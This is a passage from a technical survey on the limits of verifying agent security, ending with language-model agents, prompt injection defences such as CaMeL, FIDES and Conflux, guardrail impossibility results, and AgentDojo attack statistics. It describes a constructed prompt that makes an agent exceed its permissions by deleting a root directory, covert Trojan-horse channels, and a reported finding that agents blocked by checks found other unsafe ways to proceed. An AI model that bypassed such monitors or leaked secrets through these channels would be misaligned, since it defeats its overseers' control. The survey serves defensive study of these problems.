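An action can require a fact to be present but cannot require one to be absent, so extra facts never block an action. This makes the system equivalent to a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places. An algorithm with exponential memory can decide whether a Petri net can ever have at least a given number of tokens in each place. Checking whether the agents can reach a critical configuration is a problem of this kind. If they cannot reach one, the search for the goal can ignore critical configurations, which makes it the same kind of problem.

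In a system that does not comply, a plan has to steer around the critical configurations. That requirement provides a way to test whether a fact is absent, which is enough to simulate a counter machine. This is a program with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero, and it can compute anything that a Turing machine can. Kanovich and colleagues represent each counter by the number of copies of some fact, such as "voucher". To test whether a counter is zero, the plan chooses between two branches:

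1. The "not zero" branch requires a voucher, so it is available only if the counter is not zero.
2. The "zero" branch is always available, but it leads to a checkpoint where having a voucher is critical.

A plan that wrongly chooses "zero" reaches a critical configuration and so does not comply. A compliant plan can therefore reach the goal if and only if the counter machine reaches its final state. The proof uses only two agents and finitely many different facts, and all the critical configurations consist of public facts.

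The search for a weakly compliant plan is decidable if every action is *balanced*, meaning that it adds exactly as many facts as it removes. The number of facts then stays constant, so there are only finitely many configurations. System compliance and weak plan compliance are both PSPACE-complete in this case.

Under this restriction, no agent can keep a log that grows forever. To store a new fact, the tracking agent must give up an old one or fill one of the empty slots the model started with. If the real tracking agent has more slots than the model, the result does not apply to it. Kanovich and colleagues also note that their methods require full information about every agent's actions and policies, which the tank is unlikely to have.

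### Finite systems and observers with a clock

Verification can sometimes be decidable even when an observer remembers everything. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) considers a system with finitely many states and two agents, H and L. L must not learn anything about what H does. H could be the tank's navigation unit and L the tracking agent. At each step both agents act, the system changes state and each agent observes part of the new state.

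L remembers all its observations and actions and draws every conclusion that follows from them. It also has a clock, which matters because attackers have worked out cryptographic keys by measuring how long a computer takes to use them.

Cassez and colleagues compare three definitions of security:

- *Nondeducibility on inputs:* whatever L has observed, H could have performed any sequence of actions of the same length.
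- *Nondeducibility on strategies:* whatever strategy H uses to choose its actions, the set of things L might observe is the same.
- *Restrictiveness:* one can sort the system's states into groups so that L observes the same thing throughout a group, and H's choice of action never affects which groups can come next.

The difference between inputs and strategies matters if H contains a Trojan horse, a hidden program designed to send secrets to L. Suppose the system picks a random bit that only H sees. H then enters a bit, and L's screen shows 0 if the two bits match and 1 otherwise. L cannot tell what H entered, because it does not know the random bit, so the system satisfies nondeducibility on inputs. But a Trojan horse in H can read the random bit, so it can enter the same bit to send 0 and the opposite bit to send 1. It can send L a message of any length by repeating this.

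All three definitions are decidable for finite systems, but at very different costs:

| Definition | What the algorithm keeps track of | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeducibility on inputs | A set of states that the system may be in | PSPACE-complete |
| Nondeducibility on strategies | A collection of such sets, one for each thing H might know | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Restrictiveness | One division of the states into groups | Polynomial time |

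For a system with 20 states, recording one set of states takes 20 bits, but recording an arbitrary collection of sets takes about a million. The algorithm for restrictiveness starts by grouping states that look the same to L and splits a group whenever its members can lead to different groups. It needs at most as many rounds as there are states.

Restrictiveness implies nondeducibility on strategies, which in turn implies nondeducibility on inputs. Passing the restrictiveness check, which takes the least computation, therefore proves that a system meets the other two definitions, but a system can meet them and still fail the check. Suppose L's screen will eventually either blink or stay steady. If H's first action is 0, the system chooses between the two later, and if H's first action is 1, the system chooses immediately. L might see either outcome in both cases, so H cannot use its action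 to send a message. The system still fails the check because a state in which both outcomes are possible cannot be in the same group as a state in which only one is possible.

Cassez and colleagues recommend restrictiveness for automatic verification, although they do not know how many secure practical systems it would reject. Another problem with the nondeducibility definitions is that combining two secure systems can produce an insecure one.

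If L has no clock and cannot count H's steps, both kinds of nondeducibility are PSPACE-complete. The clock therefore makes verification take more computation but leaves it decidable. Unlimited memory can make the problem undecidable even without a clock, as it does for systems with a stack, a store that can grow without limit but gives access only to its top item.

Verification in polynomial time can still be impractical, because the time is polynomial in the number of states. An agent with only 30 bits of memory can have about a billion states. The upper bound that Cassez and colleagues prove for their algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of states, so for this agent it is about 10^27. In practice, a developer would have to check a much smaller model of the agent and make sure that it leaves out nothing important.

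All three definitions are also much stricter than data security, because they forbid L from learning anything about H's actions, including facts that aren't on a list of secrets. If the navigation unit's actions affect how much fuel the tank uses, a harmless fuel report can violate the definitions.

### Limiting the number of sessions

Bonatti and colleagues trust certain software to check identities and protect messages. That software relies on cryptographic protocols, short scripts that specify what each participant should send and what reply to expect. One run of the script is a session. Researchers usually assume that an attacker controls the network and can read, block, alter and invent messages, but can decrypt a message only with the right key. The verification problem is to determine whether this attacker can learn a given secret.

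This resembles data security with a fixed consequence relation, since the attacker makes inferences by taking messages apart and putting new ones together. The attacker can also take part in many sessions at once and use an answer from one in another.

The problem is undecidable when the number of sessions is unlimited, even if the cryptography is perfect. *Decidable Inductive Invariants for Verification of Cryptographic Protocols with Unbounded Sessions* (2019) identifies the main obstacle as *nonces*, fresh random numbers that participants use to tell sessions apart. Unlimited sessions require an unlimited supply of nonces. The counter machine of Kanovich and colleagues, by contrast, needs no new values, because its agents can loop and store any number of copies of a fact.

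With a fixed number of sessions, deciding whether a protocol is insecure is NP-complete, as Rusinowitch and Turuani proved in *Protocol insecurity with a finite number of sessions, composed keys is NP-complete*. The attacker can still send messages of any size, so there are infinitely many possible attacks. But if an attack exists, there is one whose message sizes are at most proportional to the size of the problem, as long as repeated parts of a message are stored only once. An algorithm can therefore guess a small attack and check it quickly.

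As with the access matrix, the proof of membership in NP contained an error, which Liang and Verma (2008) reported and corrected in *A Note on An NP-completeness Proof for Cryptographic Protocol Insecurity*.

Later work extended the result to more kinds of protocol and more properties:

- *Deciding security properties for cryptographic protocols. Application to key cycles* (2007) proved NP-completeness for authentication, time constraints and key cycles. In the simplest key cycle, a key encrypts itself.
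- *Solving the insecurity problem for assertions* (2023) showed that the problem remains in NP when participants also send assertions, which are logical statements about the data in their messages.
- *Protocol insecurity with finitely many sessions and XOR* (2025) gave an NP procedure for protocols that combine messages with XOR. This operation makes analysis harder because two copies of the same message cancel out.

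Limiting the number of sessions can miss attacks that need more, so a protocol that passes the check for three sessions may still fail with four. Some verification tools have this limitation. Others allow any number of sessions but represent nonces less precisely, which can cause false alarms, or may run forever on some protocols.

A designer can sometimes change a protocol so that checking a small number of sessions is enough. *Dynamic Tags for Security Protocols* (Arapinis, Delaune and Kremer, 2014) describes such a transformation. The participants agree on a new identifier for each session and include it in their encrypted messages, so an attacker cannot reuse a message from one session in another. If the original protocol is secure for a certain number of sessions, the transformed one is secure for any number. For several standard security properties, checking a single session is enough.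 The transformation requires the participants to exchange extra messages.

Privacy requirements can be harder to check than secrecy. An attacker who doesn't learn a voter's name, for example, may still notice a difference between two possible votes. Ruling this out requires showing that two versions of a protocol look the same to the attacker. *A survey of symbolic methods for establishing equivalence-based properties in cryptographic protocols* (2016) describes a class of protocols with unlimited sessions for which secrecy is decidable but this kind of equivalence is not.

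### Programs that act on their own beliefs

The tank might also base its answers on its own uncertain beliefs. A developer could program the tank to report its fuel level only if the tank is at least 95 per cent certain that the tracking agent does not know the region. A program whose tests refer to the agent's own probabilistic beliefs is a *belief program*. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) examines when an algorithm can check what such a program will do.

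One example is a robot looking for coffee at position 2 on a line. It starts at position 0 or somewhere to the left, but believes it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. When it tries to move one step east, it succeeds half the time and cannot tell whether it has moved. It also wrongly believes that its coffee sensor is perfect. The sensor detects the coffee only 80 per cent of the time at position 2, and gives a false signal 10 per cent of the time at positions 1 and 3.

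The developer wants to know whether there is more than a 5 per cent chance that, after one move and one use of the sensor, the robot is certain it has reached the coffee. There are infinitely many possible starting positions, but only three cases matter:

- From position 0, the robot reaches position 1 with probability 0.5, and the sensor then gives a false signal with probability 0.1. The chance is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent.
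- From position −1, the robot reaches position 0 at best, where the sensor never gives a signal. The chance is zero.
- From any position further left, the chance is also zero.

The answer is no, and whenever the robot does become certain within these two steps, it is wrong, because it is at position 1, so a guarantee about an agent's beliefs does not guarantee that they match the world.

Verification is undecidable in general, even for programs with simple actions. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and move between them with fixed probabilities as they read a string of letters. No algorithm can decide whether some string brings such an automaton to an accepting state with at least a given probability. Liu and Lakemeyer write a belief program that chooses letters one at a time and stops once it believes strongly enough that the automaton is in an accepting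 state. The agent's beliefs can take infinitely many values because there are infinitely many ways to distribute probability among the finitely many states.

Simplifying the actions does not necessarily help. Verification remains undecidable in both of these cases:

- The effect of each outcome does not depend on the current state, but its probability may.
- The probability of each outcome does not depend on the current state, but its effect may.

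Liu and Lakemeyer leave open the case in which neither depends on the current state, but they show that the problem is decidable for requirements with a fixed number of steps, such as the question about the robot. The algorithm sorts the infinitely many possible starting situations into finitely many types and checks each type separately. They give no limit on how long this takes.

The restriction excludes requirements about the whole future, such as "the robot eventually becomes certain that it has found the coffee" or "the tank never becomes 95 per cent certain of something false".

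### Restricting the agent or the observer

The last column of the table shows whose abilities each restriction limits. "Agent" means the system the developer is trying to verify, and "observer" means whoever might learn a secret or gain a right.

| System and question | Restriction | Cost | What it excludes | Whom it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access matrix: can a right spread? | One operation per command | NP-complete | Creating a file and recording its owner in one command | Both |
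| Take-grant: can a right spread? | Fixed rules for passing on rights | Linear time | Custom rules, such as "take only repair rights" | Both |
| Collaborating agents: can they reach a critical configuration? | Finitely many different facts, and no tests for absence | EXPSPACE-complete | New values, and actions that depend on a fact being absent | Both |
| Collaborating agents: is there a weakly compliant plan? | Balanced actions | PSPACE-complete | Logs that grow without limit | Both |
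| Information flow: can L learn what H does? | Finitely many states | Polynomial time to EXPSPACE-complete, depending on the definition | Systems with unlimited memory | Agent |
| Protocols: can an attacker learn a secret? | Fixed number of sessions | NP-complete | Attacks that need more sessions | Agent |
| Belief programs: does the program meet a requirement? | Fixed number of steps | Decidable, with no known limit in the source paper | Requirements about the whole future | Agent |

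Some restrictions limit only the observer. One takes away L's clock. Another makes database leaks decidable by limiting the recipient's background knowledge to frontier-guarded rules. A third keeps the tank's table finite by banning recursive consequence rules for the modelled recipient. But in epistemic planning, requiring all actions to depend only on plain facts limits everyone.

A developer can build a restriction on the agent into its program, for example by giving the tank a fixed amount of memory or making it refuse sessions after the tenth. Restrictions on the observer are assumptions about software that someone else controls, so they must not underestimate what that software can do. A proof that assumes the tracking agent has no clock or a limited memory does not guarantee the tank's security if the assumption is wrong.

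## Do these limits and guarantees apply to agents built on language models?

The restrictions above suit programs that a developer writes line by line. In an agent built on a large language model, the model reads instructions, messages and documents in ordinary language and chooses the next step. That step may be a reply or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as send an e-mail or change a database record. Ordinary code carries out the calls and returns the results to the model. Nobody can tell from the model's parameters what it will do next, but the developer can make the code around it as simple as they like.

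### A halting problem in a prompt

In *SoK*, a survey of security research on agents built on language models, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. For any Turing machine M and input w, they write a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that tells the agent to ignore all other instructions, simulate M on w, and delete the system's root directory if and only if M halts. The agent has no permission to delete anything, so it exceeds its permissions exactly if M halts.

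This is the proof of Theorem 7.3 in *Secure Agents*, with a prompt in place of IMPACT's rules. It holds only if the model follows the prompt without error for as long as M runs and has unlimited storage for the tape. Shi and colleagues cite research showing that agents with external memory and repeated tool use can compute anything a Turing machine can.

They also argue that permission checks fail even when they consider context. A command that lists files may prepare for a later command that deletes them, so a check on the listing would have to predict everything the agent does afterwards. But a monitor can prevent the deletion without recognising the preparation, because it can allow the listing and block the deletion when the agent attempts it.

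Another of their examples is harder to answer. An agent with permission to read e-mail can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. The permission allows both uses, and would even if the agent were perfectly predictable, so the problem is an imprecise policy rather than undecidability.

### Guards for text and monitors for actions

Many companies place a guard between a model and its users. The guard is a program that reads each output and either blocks it or lets it through. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* when such a guard can be exact, meaning both sound and complete. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden strings and assume that the model can produce every finite string, given a suitable prompt and random choices. Under that assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

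If an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can simply run it. For the converse, suppose there is an exact guard. The following procedure then decides whether any string w is forbidden:

1. Try prompts and random choices one after another until the model outputs w. By assumption, this search ends.
2. Give the guard w and the prompt that produced it.
3. Report the guard's verdict, which is right because the guard is exact.

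For an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy. A sound guard must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs. Any guard that makes random choices is still wrong at least half the time on some output.

| What the policy forbids | Does an exact guard exist? |
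|---|---|
| Text containing a phrase from a list | Yes |
| False sentences of arithmetic | No |
| Programs that perform a named harmful action | No |
| Messages that lead a perfectly obedient recipient to perform a harmful action | No |

The recipient in the last row runs any program it receives, without errors and with no limits on time or memory. It resembles the tracking agent that receives a number n and runs program n. Amer and colleagues stress that the result is not a theorem about persuading people.

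No guard can always determine from a program's text whether the program will perform a harmful action, but a monitor can check each action just before the program performs it. The monitor enforces a ban exactly if someone has specified the forbidden actions and the monitor can observe every action and stop the forbidden ones in time. However, if the violation is the delivery of a forbidden string, the monitor has to determine whether the string is forbidden before delivering it, and no monitor can always do that correctly for an undecidable policy.

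Action security and data security differ in the same way. A monitor can enforce an action rule such as "never set the speed for the tracking agent" whether the tank runs on hand-written rules or a language model. For data security, it can stop the tank from helping the tracking agent work out the exact location only if that agent's reasoning is known and simple enough to calculate.

### Do deployed agents fit the assumptions?

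A real model stops at some maximum output length, and there are only finitely many strings up to that length, so an exact guard exists for any policy. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can take any length limit and construct the right guard for it. A developer may therefore know that an exact guard exists but have no way to find it. Amer and colleagues point out, though, that their theorem does not show that the guard for a particular system is unavailable or takes a lot of computation.

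The proof assumes that every string is a possible output, but it only needs the model to be able to output the strings used in the reduction, such as a program that simulates a given Turing machine and then does something forbidden. Models that write software can produce many such programs, up to their length limit.

An organisation also wants to check one agent, not all possible agents, and people have proved particular programs correct, including an operating-system kernel. Someone who uses a language model cannot rewrite the parts that are hard to verify, as the tank's developer could, but can restrict what the model's outputs can cause.

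Finally, a guard's errors may be rare in practice. For any pattern of use and any δ > 0, some sound guard blocks a permitted output with a probability below δ. Such a guard passes the permitted outputs in a finite set that covers more than 1 − δ of all use, and blocks everything else. Building it requires correctly sorting the finite set into permitted and forbidden outputs, and no algorithm can do this for every finite set if the policy is undecidable.

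Averages also say little about attackers. Suppose a fraction α of uses is hostile, a hostile user gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ

If one use in a thousand is hostile, one hostile attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million, the average loss is at least $100 per use, even if the guard handles all non-hostile uses perfectly.

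### Why the check needs information the model lacks

Much of the recent work on agent security concerns prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document or message as an instruction when it should only be data. Training and filters make this less common but do not rule it out.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, argue for putting the decisive check outside the model. We can adapt their argument to the tank by comparing two runs in which the agent reads the same order to slow down. The command centre wrote the order in one run, and the tracking agent wrote it in the other. If the text and the user's request are identical, a deterministic check that has only the model's input must give the same verdict both times, so it either allows a forbidden speed change or blocks a legitimate one. To get both right, the check needs a record of who wrote the order.

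Permissions alone are not enough either, because an agent that may order both fuel and repairs cannot tell from its permissions which one the crew wants. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore let the model choose an action and use separate software to decide whether the agent may perform it.

### CaMeL: fix the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. Going by the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, the system works as follows:

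1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, such as a date or an address, a separate model without any tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the call and the records of its arguments, and allows or denies it.

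An earlier design by Simon Willison also separated the two models, which keeps a document from changing the plan but not from changing the data the plan uses. Suppose the crew asks the agent to send the tank's position to the address in the latest order, and someone has replaced that address with the tracking agent's. The plan is unchanged, but the interpreter's record shows that only the command centre may read the position, so the policy stops the message.

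*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and proves that untrusted data cannot break the integrity of the plan and that the system complies with its policies. It also lists ways in which the design falls short of noninterference, the stricter requirement that protected or untrusted data have no effect at all on what an observer sees:

- Untrusted data can determine which branch of a plan the interpreter follows, and so which actions outsiders see.
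- The interpreter misses some dependencies. Suppose a plan starts with "approved = no" and changes this to "yes" if an e-mail contains an approval. If the e-mail contains none, the value stays "no" and the interpreter still treats it as trusted, although it depends on the e-mail.
- CaMeL's procedure for retrying a failed step leaks information.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the time a plan takes may reveal secrets, and that CaMeL trusts the user's own request completely.

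The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which some of the data contain planted instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), summarising CaMeL's results, says it stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the security but not the performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that CaMeL's usefulness collapsed when its policies were on. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL when it used one of the models tested, so separating the models gave little protection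 in that case.

CaMeL's original evaluation counted two successful attacks. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as directed by a document, a case its designers had excluded from the threats they meant to stop. The other was a scoring error caused by an agent that quoted hotel reviews word for word. Because other systems fail on much the same cases, *The LLMbda Calculus* interprets them as a general limit of tracking information flow. If the user wants the agent to obey a document, knowing where the instructions came from does not show whether they are the ones the user had in mind.

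### FIDES: hide untrusted text from the planner

A CaMeL plan exists before the agent has seen any data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the model decides step by step. FIDES uses the labels for permitted readers described earlier and adds a label for whether data are trusted. Data derived from two sources count as trusted only if both sources do. Two policies use these labels:

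- The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.
- It may send data only to recipients who are all permitted to read it.

With the first policy alone, an agent could do almost nothing after reading one untrusted e-mail. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the last three e-mails and add any meeting request to the calendar. A separate model without tools reads the e-mails and answers yes or no to whether they contain a request. The planning model sees only that answer. If it is yes, the separate model extracts the details into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without seeing its contents. A policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source because such an answer can hardly carry a hidden instruction.

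Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two possible versions of the agent's data, d₁ and d₂, that agree on everything public, and let g be the effect on the data of a particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public.

For a fixed sequence of steps, secrets therefore have no effect on public data. An equivalent definition, which resembles data security, is that the observer cannot use the public results of these steps to rule out any starting data it considered possible before.

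However, the definition does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose the tank's agent orders repairs only when the tank is at the support centre. The order contains no secret, so explicit secrecy holds, but anyone who sees it can infer that the tank is there. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

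They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. After they had corrected the benchmark's scoring errors, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES without its policies. With policies, none succeeded against either. What FIDES adds is usefulness under the policies, as the percentages of tasks completed without an attack show:

| Environment | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
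|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES did worse in the travel tasks because the policies rarely blocked the basic agent there, while GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Both models are long out of date, so current ones would probably lose less performance. But some of the loss is intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid.

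The test also had an advantage over a real deployment, because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and a mislabelled field can let an attack through.

### Conflux: ask who influenced the action

The tank in the earlier example could not tell whether the command centre had considered the tracking agent's request for a speed change or merely forwarded it. Conflux addresses this problem by keeping a record of everyone whose information reached the decision. Let D be this set of people and agents. The agent may perform an action only if

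every member of D has permission to perform it.

If the tracking agent's message influenced the speed change, the tracking agent is in D. It has no permission to change the speed, so Conflux blocks the action, even though the order came from the command centre. The permissions come from the organisation's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write separate policies for the agent.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action that passes this check exceeds the permissions of anyone who influenced it. The theorem depends on five assumptions:

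- Every action with an outside effect goes through the check.
- The records name everyone who influenced the action, including anyone who only affected which tool or recipient the model chose.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action it carries out is the one it checked, under permissions that are still current.
- D is known and not empty.

Complete records are the hardest of these to guarantee. If a trusted officer copies text from the tracking agent into a new document and the system records only the officer as its author, the tracking agent is missing from D. A relay that forwards only some messages also influences the decision, even if it writes nothing.

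The rule can also block legitimate work. Each source the agent reads can only reduce what it may do, so the order of reading matters. If one document authorises fuel orders and another, by a different author, authorises repairs, an agent that has read both may be unable to order either. It can avoid this by handling each job in a separate branch with access to only one of the documents. A single action that needs both documents is still blocked unless both authors have permission for it.

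Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, Conflux has no informative test results for security or usefulness. Its AgentDojo runs only read data, so they did not test whether it blocks harmful actions. The theorem also does not cover messages, confidentiality or the details of an action. For example, permission to make payments does not guarantee that the amount or payee is safe.

### ToolGuardian: rules about tools and combinations

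*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) addresses tools whose behaviour differs from their descriptions. The system gathers facts about a tool from its description, its calls to the operating system, test runs with mock data and, if available, its source code. It then applies logical rules to these facts to decide whether to admit the tool (a static check) and whether each call suits the current task (a dynamic check). For example, one rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The approach is close to the rule language of *Secure Agents*.

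The test used eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants. Without source code, the rules rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones, but they restricted all eight harmless tools. With source code, the rules rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones. The source code revealed powerful functions that both legitimate administrative tools and malicious ones need.

At run time, the system judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. Eight of them involved several steps, such as reading database records and then updating a project on GitHub. Each step may be fine by itself, but together they can send private records to an outside service. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations from a hand-coded version of the policy, it wrongly allowed four of these eight. They concede that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mainly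 shows that the rules work as intended. ToolGuardian applies its rules consistently, but there is no proof that the rules cover every dangerous tool or combination.

### What happens after a refusal

Blocking a forbidden action does not ensure that the agent then finishes the task properly. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on a simulated airline help desk whose software carries out any well-formed request, even if it violates company policy. They added four small programs that check proposed changes against the booking database. One checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation. When a program blocks a change, it returns the reason to the agent.

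With the small model GPT-4o mini, the checks raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. The checks made the agent more useful here because the forbidden changes would have ruined the task anyway. Most of the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another of the four checks was right only 5 per cent of the time. Reddy and colleagues also let a change through if the checking program crashes, whereas a developer who wants a sound check would have to block it.

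Other results are far less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safety rules for such agents. In one study, checks blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The review calls for replication because this finding rests on a single study.

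Writing the rules is also difficult. On one benchmark in the review, language models preserved the meaning of only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of descriptions when translating them into a formal planning language. A monitor that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule can still allow the harm the rule was supposed to prevent.

### Do any of these designs protect against inference?

The four designs make different promises, and each promise holds only if the labels, records or rules behind it are right.

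| Design | What it provides | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot rewrite the plan, and every tool call obeys the policies | Choice of branch, missed dependencies, timing |
| FIDES | Secret data do not flow directly into public data | What the choice of steps reveals |
| Conflux | Everyone who influenced an action has permission to perform it | Messages, confidentiality, amounts and payees |
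| ToolGuardian | Consistent rules for tools and sequences of calls | Behaviour that the evidence or the rules miss |

All four can enforce bans on particular actions, so they are closest to action security. Conflux also counts indirect influence, which Bonatti and colleagues' definition does not, but it checks actions one at a time and doesn't check for forbidden sequences.

For secrets, CaMeL and FIDES offer more than surface security. A filter that searches for the tank's coordinates would miss a message that describes the place in words, but the label on the coordinates also applies to any description based on them. Neither system is data secure, however, because labels follow the agent's use of data and don't account for what the recipient can infer. If the tracking agent may read the fuel level, both systems let the tank report it, even when the tracking agent can combine it with the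 region to work out the location. The developer could forbid all fuel reports to the tracking agent, but that would also block the harmless ones.

A series of short answers can also reveal a lot. Suppose a FIDES policy allows an agent to release yes-or-no answers about a secret location because each contains little information. Twenty such answers can distinguish more than a million possible locations.

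ToolGuardian's rules about combinations are closer to what the tank needs, but they detect sequences of tool calls, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside service. They do not calculate what follows from several permitted answers. Amer and colleagues also exclude combinations of permitted outputs from their analysis.

Such a calculation could fit into these designs. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could keep a history of labelled messages and actions and check any condition on it before the next tool call. The compiled table from *Secure Agents* is one such condition, under which the agent refuses if the history contains a recent report of low fuel and someone else may have reported the region. The developer would still need a correct approximation of the recipient, which information about the agent's own data flows cannot supply.

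### Experiments with combined answers

One alternative is to let the language model itself estimate what the recipient could infer. Patil and colleagues, whose experiment with John's heart condition appeared earlier, tested several versions of this idea in 119 scenarios. Each defending agent had one table of data and knew what kind of data the others held, but not the contents. The scenarios came in pairs, one with a sensitive conclusion and one with a harmless conclusion that also required several agents' answers. The strictest measure is the percentage of pairs in which the questioner reached the harmless conclusion but not the sensitive one:

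| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 21.7 | 20.5 | 44.3 |
| The same, with a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 21.2 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 49.0 | 50.6 | 59.3 |
| Several votes by one defender, any of which can block | 57.4 | 56.1 | 52.2 |
| Pooled records, with a veto for each defender | 52.9 | 61.8 | 57.8 |

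Ordinary reasoning may have given the two weaker models no protection. The questioner failed to reach the sensitive conclusion in 31.1 per cent of cases with Qwen3-32B and 34.1 per cent with Gemini, but with each model it failed to reach the harmless conclusion equally often. The study counts every failure to reach a sensitive conclusion as a successful defence, so some of these "blocked" cases could be mistakes by the questioner.

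The second row shows that an agent can have a log without being able to reason from it. When given the dangerous combinations and the earlier questions, GPT-5 blocked 92.1 per cent of sensitive cases, up from 70.5 per cent, but Qwen3-32B did not improve. These agents had to recognise the connection themselves, whereas a database censor calculates what follows from each reply.

A single Qwen3-32B defender that voted several times, and refused if any vote was against answering, did better than defenders that pooled their records of what they had seen. Part of the benefit of pooling may therefore come from giving more voters a veto. With Gemini, however, pooling did better, mainly because it blocked fewer harmless requests.

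Even the best combination of model and defence failed in 38 per cent of pairs, by leaking the sensitive conclusion, withholding the harmless one or both. These percentages are not an upper limit on the risk from other attackers, because Qwen3-32B played the attacker every time and a more capable model might have inferred more from the same answers.
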